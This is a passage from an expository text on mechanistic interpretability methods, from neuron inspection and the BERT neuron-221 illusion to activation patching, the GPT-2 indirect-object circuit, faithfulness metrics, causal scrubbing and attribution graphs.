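The episode supports the warning about metrics, with two qualifications. First, the researchers expressed what they found by inspection as a number, the frequency of each feature. A plot of these frequencies would have shown that something was wrong without anyone reading a single feature, but someone first had to know to make that plot. Second, inspection showed that these autoencoders were poor but not why. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a training recipe that uses a tanh penalty again, together with a learned threshold below which activations become zero and a small extra penalty on features that fail to fire. Anthropic's team has still kept inspecting features, and another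 note in its Transformer Circuits Thread explains that an autoencoder's loss is an imperfect guide to how useful its features are.

### The signal of structure

Researchers who can't use statistical significance need another way to tell a discovery from an accident. Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure", which is any structure in the observations that cannot be an artefact of measurement or have come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands what. A significance test checks a hypothesis chosen beforehand, whereas a researcher can recognise a signal of structure without having predicted it, because the pattern is too complex to have arisen by chance.

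Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, published in 1665, are the model case for this kind of observation. They show rows of walled compartments, which are far too regular to be noise. A lens can distort an image or add flare, but not hundreds of small walls. Nothing else was under the microscope, so Hooke could conclude that the compartments were in the specimen without knowing what cells do.

Olah and Jermyn add that such findings are valid even if cherry-picked. Hooke might have examined hundreds of dull objects without mentioning them, and the cells he reported would still be real. Although selection is the standard objection to examples, a calculation with their second case supports this claim.

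The image classifier InceptionV1 has units called curve detectors, each of which responds to curves at one orientation. In the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah explains that later curve detectors are built from earlier ones. An earlier detector excites a later one with the same orientation and inhibits one with the opposite orientation, and the weights rotate with the orientation. Suppose there were ten earlier and ten later detectors, with 100 connections that each either excite or inhibit. If the signs were random, the chance that all 100 matched a given pattern would be about 1 in 10³⁰. There are only about 10¹³ ways to order the two groups, so even if a researcher picked the order that looked best, the chance of a match would still be about 1 in 10¹⁷. A researcher who searched a million such groups and published only the best would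 have about a 1 in 10¹¹ chance of finding the pattern by luck.

If switching off part of the network flipped 2 per cent of its film review labels at random, it would flip about 4 of the 200 labels that depend on a negation, and 6 or more about one time in five. A team looking for six examples could therefore easily find them even if the damage had nothing to do with negation.

Besides chance, researchers need to rule out the instrument and the input image as sources of the structure they see. Weights are numbers stored in the network, so researchers can read them directly, and a picture of the weights involves no input image. Olah and Jermyn contrast this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Saliency maps can look highly structured, but much of that structure may come from the image itself.

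Scaling laws are a harder example, from quantitative work. The points lie much too close to a line on logarithmic axes to be noise. But Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups both found clean lines with different slopes, and Kaplan's slope was partly an artefact of the group's methods. Such a line is good evidence that there is something to explain, but weaker evidence for any number read off it. It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from the networks and how much from the data, since some candidate explanations depend on the data's geometry.

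### *Zoom In* and the model of natural science

*Zoom In* (2020), which Olah wrote with Nick Cammarata and four others at OpenAI, claims that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. It also considers how to judge such claims. Machine learning researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, while researchers who study how people use computers preferred user studies, which test whether an explanation helps anybody. *Zoom In* suggests following natural science instead and investigating a network as one would an organism. Claims about the network should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would prove them wrong.

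Precise, true claims about a whole network are hard to make, which may be why researchers so often evaluated methods by whether they were useful. Circuits are small enough for precise claims. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited, and for the smallest circuits this becomes a mathematical question. But such claims cover only a small part of the network. Knowing how a network combines left-facing and right-facing dog heads, for example, is far from enough to predict what the whole network will do.

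This standard is more demanding than the signal of structure, which can show that a pattern is real but not that a researcher has interpreted it correctly. According to Olah, the curve detectors have passed both tests, because researchers used their understanding of the whole circuit to write a replacement for it by hand.

### Leavitt and Morcos's objection

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also asked for falsifiable claims, but thought the field was mostly failing to make them. They list *Zoom In* among many works whose claims, they say, rest only on visualizations or qualitative properties. They object that researchers often assume, without checking, that a method shows something the network really depends on and that the chosen examples are typical. An attractive picture makes both assumptions easier to accept, because it gives people a feeling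 of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They advise researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

Intuition is especially unreliable for objects with many dimensions, such as a network's activations. If a random point has one coordinate, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, it usually falls near the centre. With more coordinates, each independently following the same curve, the squared distance from the centre is the sum of the squared coordinates, which average 1 each. With 10,000 coordinates, the squared distance averages 10,000, and nearly every point lies in a thin shell about 100 units from the centre.

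Leavitt and Morcos's main evidence about single neurons concerns class selectivity, the extent to which a neuron responds to some classes of input more than others. A network may not rely on a neuron to recognize cats even if that neuron responds only to cats. In one study, networks with more selective neurons did no better on test data, and sometimes did worse. Another team removed a "sentiment neuron" from a language model and found that the model could still detect sentiment almost as well. In other experiments, though, removing selective neurons hurt performance somewhat more than removing others. Leavitt and Morcos argue that removal is a poor test because the network was trained with the neuron in place. They instead trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, which greatly reduced it. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and some performed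 better.

That shows that networks can manage without selective neurons, which is not the same as showing that an ordinary network doesn't use the ones it has. Still, it removes the easy step from "this neuron responds to cats" to "this is how the network recognizes cats". Leavitt and Morcos illustrate what they want instead by improving a single hypothesis in stages:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Remaining weakness |
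|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | No observation could refute it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist | They might exist for other reasons |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | Does not say which inputs should suffer, or test a rival |
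| Strong | Removing curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity; if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve-selective combination should do more damage | Harder to test |

Olah accepts part of this in the talk, saying that pictures of what excites a neuron work like variable names in a computer program. They suggest what the neuron does and are a little evidence for it, but being confident requires detailed investigation, which researchers did for curve detectors. This is a fair defence of the curve detectors, but it doesn't cover the many neurons that have only a picture and a name. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that causal methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, but that their hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

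### Neuron 221

Inspecting a network can mislead because the same neuron may seem to represent different things in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers, which they call neurons. They took the common approach of looking at the sentences that activate a neuron most. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a walkie-talkie or a business card.

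To find out how often this happened, the researchers showed people sets of ten sentences from four text collections and asked whether the sentences had anything in common. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 numbers in random proportions), and the rest were ten random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

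| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 | 2 |
| A random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 | 11 |

Random sentences produced fewer patterns, so the patterns were real. But random directions produced as many patterns as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no reason to think that the neuron functions as a unit in the network. The patterns also changed between collections of sentences, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

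Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the geometry of BERT's representations. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each text collection occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest out in almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together at the edge of its region, and so to resemble each other. The people judging the sets also contributed to the effect. The judge who found the most patterns per set found nearly three times as many as the judge who found the fewest.

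BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. It did so in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of the pairings of a neuron with a word. If the groups were in random order, this would happen for about one pairing in 13 million. Many of the words were common ones such as "can" and "if", which nobody would pick out as the theme of ten sentences. People inspecting the sentences had therefore missed the patterns that held across collections and found patterns specific to individual datasets.

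Olah and Jermyn could reply that a theme shared by about seven sentences out of ten is far less complex than the curve-detector weights. They also say that researchers must consider every possible source of a pattern before trusting it, and concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". They are right about that, but researchers still have to think of the possible sources, which is difficult. Before 2021, few people looking at those questions about songs would have considered that the shape of the Quora dataset might explain the pattern. The remedies, using more than one dataset and comparing neurons with random directions, turned out to take little effort.

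### The return to neurons in 2026

By the time of Olah and Jermyn's essay, much of the field had given up on interpreting neurons directly. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these features.

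Researchers challenged that view in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations using neurons could be as sparse as those using autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of grammatical agreement. In October, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay based on months of looking at neurons and circuits.

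Part of the essay retracts an example from *Zoom In*, which had illustrated superposition with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it. They had assumed that later neurons would put the car feature back together, but none did. Cammarata never saw another circuit like it. The signal of structure was correct in that the connections were real, but two experienced researchers still drew the wrong conclusion from them. Testing a prediction about the later neurons could have exposed the mistake.

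Cammarata also reports that in preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so counting whole neurons would give a different result. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even those could have two jobs in total. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then, so comparing the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures can't establish how much each change contributed to the difference.

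Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer counts, and on what counts as one thing. Cammarata did not think a single score was very important, but early reviewers felt "unanchored" without one. The reviewers had a point here, because without a count a reader could not tell a typical neuron from an attractive exception.

Inspecting individual neurons also improved the count. An automated tool had reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* had unrelated jobs. When researchers looked at those cases, they found that the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it considered only the preceding text. Other apparent mixtures had developed in steps that could be traced. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does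 not contain "iy". Such explanations carry a risk, because a person with enough ingenuity can connect almost any two things, and each neuron reclassified this way raises the percentage counted as having a single job.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has tests that guard against this better. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and "questions about songs" would probably have done well for neuron 221 on Quora. In a harder test, new text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only reflected the quirks of one collection would be unlikely to do that.

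The paper also reports that silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that few neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold, so someone tracing a single prediction in a larger model has more neurons to read.

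*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published on 23 November, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output, and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. Judged by its inputs alone, it would look like a typical polysemantic neuron. An existing automated description of those inputs did not mention the name.

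Using that idea of a neuron's role, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This agrees with Cammarata's conclusion, on a different model and by a different method, but it doesn't replicate the 90 per cent figure. Cammarata counted a pole's functions across many contexts, whereas Shone and Dunlap counted what a neuron does in one context at a time. A neuron with five unrelated functions that never occur in the same context would fail Cammarata's test but pass Shone and Dunlap's.

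Looking at outputs also partly addresses the problem raised by the BERT study, which Shone and Dunlap cite among the reasons that researchers abandoned neurons. Each neuron adds a multiple of the same set of numbers to the model's running computation, whatever text the researcher chooses. The BERT "neurons" were also entries in the final representation of a sentence, whereas the 2026 studies examine hidden units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to flag harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so their readings captured something about new text.

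Researchers still observe a neuron only on the text they feed into the network. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, which ordinary text may not contain. Some neurons do have roles that rarely appear, such as the Colorado neuron described by Tigges and colleagues, which occasionally handles tornadoes.

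## Interventions on a network's internal parts

A unit in the film-review network may be active whenever a review contains a negation and still have no effect on the label. A researcher can test for an effect by changing the unit's value and running the same review again. If no later part of the network uses that value, the label can't change.

Networks are unusually well suited to such experiments because a researcher can run the same review with and without the change and keep everything else identical. A doctor can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Any difference in the network's output therefore comes from the change, but the experiment doesn't show why the change mattered. An absurd value in almost any unit may disrupt the label, even if the unit has nothing to do with negation, so the choice of replacement value matters a great deal.

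### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with its own activations on another input. The standard example uses GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information between word positions, and it "attends" to the positions it takes information from. MLPs, which are blocks of neurons between the attention layers, process each position separately. The model outputs a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

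1. Run the model on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Record the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".
2. Run it on a prompt with the same structure and three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Save the activations.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite one head's activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
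4. Compare the logit differences. If the difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5, say, the head was carrying information that favoured "Mary". If it doesn't move, either that information was unimportant or another part made up for the loss.

The second prompt determines what the experiment tests. Both sentences describe people in a store, so a head that handles only grammar should have about the same activation in each, and swapping the activations should have little effect.

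Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by copying an activation from the first prompt into a run on the second. The two experiments can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, overwriting one leaves the answer unchanged, but copying one into the run on the second prompt restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, overwriting one destroys the answer, and copying only one doesn't restore it.

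### The circuit for indirect objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) sought to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on the same task, because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name is more probable than every other token. The circuit explains the choice between the two names, which is the easier part of the task.

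Ordinary patching changes everything that comes after a head, so it can't show whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which passes the substitute activation only to chosen later parts of the network. They started at the output and found the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input.

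"Interpretability in the Wild" concludes that GPT-2 small roughly follows this rule to identify a sentence's indirect object: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
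| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | Signal the same repetition by another route, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the prompt, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
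| Negative name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying when the name movers are off |

Wang and colleagues also supported the labels with evidence other than patching. To check that the three name movers copy names, they passed the model's representations of various names through each head's weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

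When the researchers switched off all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 per cent, because eight backup heads compensated. Someone who had tried only that experiment would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that such compensation also happens on ordinary text when a single head is removed, though it is imperfect and noisy. Perhaps 30 per cent of it comes from the step that rescales activations, which suggests that some of the "backup" is a side effect of the arithmetic.

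Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 1.1 per cent of the model's pairs of attention head and word position, but it includes 26 of the 144 heads, or 18 per cent. They also left the MLPs running throughout. The model can't do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer switched off, so the circuit depends on computations that they don't describe.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

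Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by switching off everything outside it with mean ablation. This method replaces an activation with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. The average keeps what those prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next, but removes information that identifies the name.

M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and K is a set of heads. F(X) is the mean logit difference when only the parts in X run normally, and M∖K is the model without the heads in K.

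**Faithfulness** requires that the gap between the model's performance and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, be small. The measured gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. This test is meant to catch missing backups. If a model M has two parallel circuits for a task and C includes only one, C will be perfectly faithful. But removing all of C's heads leaves C with nothing, while M still performs the task using the other circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but when they searched for the worst sets, it reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

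**Minimality** requires every head v in the circuit to matter in at least one setting, meaning that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large for some set K. Every head scored at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. That is a low bar, since a change of that size (0.036) alters the odds of "Mary" against "John" by less than 4 per cent. The definition also allowed the researchers to choose K to suit each head.

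A comparison with a cruder circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Wang and colleagues also tested a version without the backup and negative heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the circuit they proposed, probably because it lacked the heads that push against the right answer. Random removals showed that the cruder circuit was less complete, but the search for the worst sets to remove found similarly large gaps in both.

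Wang and colleagues' most persuasive test was a prediction about new prompts. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent without the insertion. Repeating "John" instead gave 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

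The rule is still only approximate. Taken literally, it discards both names when both occur twice, which leaves no answer. A forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm…*, describes 128 pairs of prompts in which a modifier contained either the right name or a neutral word. The model's accuracy fell only from 95.4 per cent with the neutral word to 94.5 per cent with the right name.

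### How far the scores move

All three criteria use F, an average over prompts, so this kind of mechanistic evidence has the usual weaknesses of a summary statistic. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured how much the 87 per cent figure depends on seemingly minor choices.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after taking percentages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then expressed the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent although it matches the model on neither prompt. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Taking percentages first also gave substantially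 higher scores on the real circuit.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections between parts instead of switching off whole parts | Higher; the median is well over 100% if the cuts respect the circuit's word positions |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower, clearly so when switching off whole parts |
| Ablate at every word position | Lower |
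| Use only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than with the indirect object first |
| Compute the mean from more three-name prompts | Higher |

The first row complicates the original claim because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. Under the test that best fits this description, the circuit scores higher than the full model.

Scores also varied greatly between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Each score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so a very small denominator can inflate it. If the circuit's difference is 2 and the full model's is 0.01, the score is 20,000 per cent. But a few tiny denominators cannot explain why scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average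 but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well.

Miller and colleagues do not think that one ablation method is right for every purpose. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all should set activations to zero, which removes that information too. Mean ablation suits someone who takes the name for granted and asks how the model chooses it. The ablation method is thus part of the definition of the task, and a score such as "87 per cent faithful" means little unless the method is stated. Miller and colleagues list seven earlier studies, no two of which used the same method, so readers can't compare their scores directly.

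Other tests suggest that some published circuits contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to several circuits and found that removing 20 per cent of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass the faithfulness test even if the functions of its heads are mislabeled, because the test changes nothing inside the circuit. *Causal Scrubbing*, from Redwood Research, the AI safety group where the indirect object circuit was discovered, describes a stricter test that also checks the labels.

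Researchers first draw their explanation as a diagram of what each part computes and from which inputs. The method then makes every swap that should be harmless if the diagram is right. Suppose the diagram says that one part of the film-review network records only whether a review contains a negation. The test replaces that part's activation on "not a good film" with its activation on "I never laughed". Both reviews contain a negation, so the label should not change. If it does, the part carries other information that the network uses. The method also gives parts left out of the diagram activations from random inputs.

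The method works backwards from the output and makes all these swaps at once, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. The score compares the resulting performance with the original. A score of 100 per cent means that the swaps did not reduce performance, and 0 per cent means that performance fell to the level measured after shuffling the correct answers.

Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. One claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output, and two further claims described how those heads compute it. The first claim scored 88 per cent when combined with one of the further claims, 84 per cent with the other, and 72 per cent with both. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. Even 72 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that gave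 every sequence the same probability would also score well above zero. The original network was almost always right and very confident, so shuffling the answers makes it confidently wrong and its loss very high.

The team also tested a standard account of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences. The account recovered 35 per cent of the performance. Allowing information to flow along more paths raised that to 86 per cent, though the companion post, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, reports 89 per cent.

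Variengien later applied causal scrubbing to the indirect object circuit. With the MLPs unrestricted, as in the original study, the circuit kept 50 per cent of the logit difference. It kept 22 per cent in a stricter version that allowed only direct interactions between the heads inside the circuit. Variengien offers two reasons why these figures are lower than the 87 per cent found in the original test. Scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other prompts, which does more damage than replacing them with averages, as the original test did. Scrubbing also tests paths, whereas the original test let a name mover head receive correct information from other heads by routes that the circuit doesn't include.

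In the 50 per cent experiment, the logit difference had a mean of 1.85 and a standard deviation of 2.13 over 100 prompts. The standard error is only 0.21, so the fall in the average is real. But if the values followed a bell curve, about a fifth would be below zero, where the model prefers the wrong name. Variengien suspects that different names trigger different structures in the model. Variengien writes that the circuit may be one of the best small sets of paths to look at, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a short description of them.

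An explanation can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong. The test cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data, because a swap that preserves one also preserves the other. An explanation can also score too high if it omits parts of the network that work against the behaviour, as the cruder circuit did by leaving out the negative name movers.

Few people have used the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, wrote in a later review that the method makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive, and that the results led the team to abandon interpretability within months. A reply points out that some explanations of tiny networks, such as one trained to do modular arithmetic, have held up well. So far, some short explanations have survived strict tests in very small networks, but short explanations have lost a lot of accuracy in GPT-2, which is itself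 small by current standards.

### Attribution graphs for single prompts

The indirect object circuit is meant to cover thousands of similar prompts, and the variation between them is one of its main weaknesses. Researchers at Anthropic took the opposite approach and explained one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and their effects on each other.

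The first step is to train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate what the MLPs compute instead of reconstructing activations. Only a few of its features are active at a time. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that is easier to read but less accurate. For a smaller test model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's about half the time on prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

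For the prompt under study, the researchers then add error terms that correct for the differences between the two models, and freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original. This makes the outputs match exactly, but the match is not evidence for the explanation because the error terms guarantee it.

With attention frozen, a feature with activation a, connected to a later feature with weight w, adds a × w to that feature's input. The later feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. The full graph can have millions of connections, so a program keeps only those with the most influence on the output. This pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. People then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

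Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to lead to "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

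The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and the model gave other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced completions that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the best of these tests, because just damaging the model would be unlikely to produce the correct capital of a different state.

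Some intervention results don't fit a simple explanation. When a model added 36 and 59, suppressing features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and advise caution about such readings. The first result alone would have made the explanation look very convincing.

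The interventions are also less independent than they look. The researchers often set features to negative multiples of their normal values, and they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some effects on intermediate features agree with the graph by construction, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which removes one way of fitting the explanation to the results.

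Ameisen and colleagues checked this more systematically by comparing one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers. The graphs therefore seem more reliable about which features matter than about the details of long chains.

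Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This rough estimate depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying. Publishing it was still useful, because otherwise readers would have seen only successes. They describe their case studies as a biased sample and as proofs that certain mechanisms exist. In about half the rhyming poems they examined for one case study, they found that Haiku activated features for the last word of a line before starting the line. This supports the claim that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so, because the transcoder may have missed some plans.

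Many of the failures occur because attribution graphs treat attention patterns as frozen, so they cannot explain why the model attended to particular tokens. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature that is active on the text following "(B)", without explaining how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Attribution graphs would also miss much of what Wang and colleagues found, since the indirect object circuit consists of attention heads. In another case, a garbled request for malware, the graph contained almost nothing but error terms at the garbled words.

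Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a version of the method for models with public weights, so other groups can check such claims on their own models.

### Stating the assumptions

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted change and still be misleading. Suppose a network contains two numbers, u and v. On real reviews, u is 1 if there is a negation and −1 if there isn't, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. On the same reviews, v is always 0, though the label would flip if v reached 1. A researcher suspects that negation is stored in the sum u + v, and patches that sum by changing both numbers equally. A review without a negation has the values (−1, 0), which sum to −1. To raise the sum to 1, as in a review with a negation, the researcher adds 1 to each number, giving (0, 1). The label flips because v is now 1, which never happens on real reviews.

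In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of a language model's activations can create this illusion by activating a dormant pathway. Repeating the same patch on thousands of reviews would not expose the error, because the problem is one of identifiability. The researcher needs a different experiment, such as changing u and v separately.

Lin and Liu (May 2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions under which their experiments identify a cause, as economists already do when they estimate causal effects from data. They propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and how they support it. In the main text, authors would list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the indirect object circuit, these assumptions would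 include that the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task and that patching does not activate other pathways.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six partly discussed such assumptions. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, three partly distinguished them, and two clearly did. Those two were both about the failures of interpretability methods.

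One person coded the ten papers, which were chosen deliberately, and the authors accept that the audit can't show how common the problem is. None of the ten had such a section, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 26 per cent of all papers having one, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In a second audit, of 30 papers, two coders also found no such sections. However, they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section of the main text would not appear, so this result adds almost no evidence.

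The coders also disagreed about the finer judgements. They gave the same answer 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.26. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an argument about causes, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

Lin and Liu's account of Wang and colleagues is a further reason for doubt. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads and never considered the possibility of parallel pathways. The circuit has 26 heads, the completeness criterion exists to detect parallel pathways, and Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by looking for such pathways. The audit also records no test that could have proved the circuit wrong, but the search for the worst sets of heads was such a test, and the circuit failed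 it.

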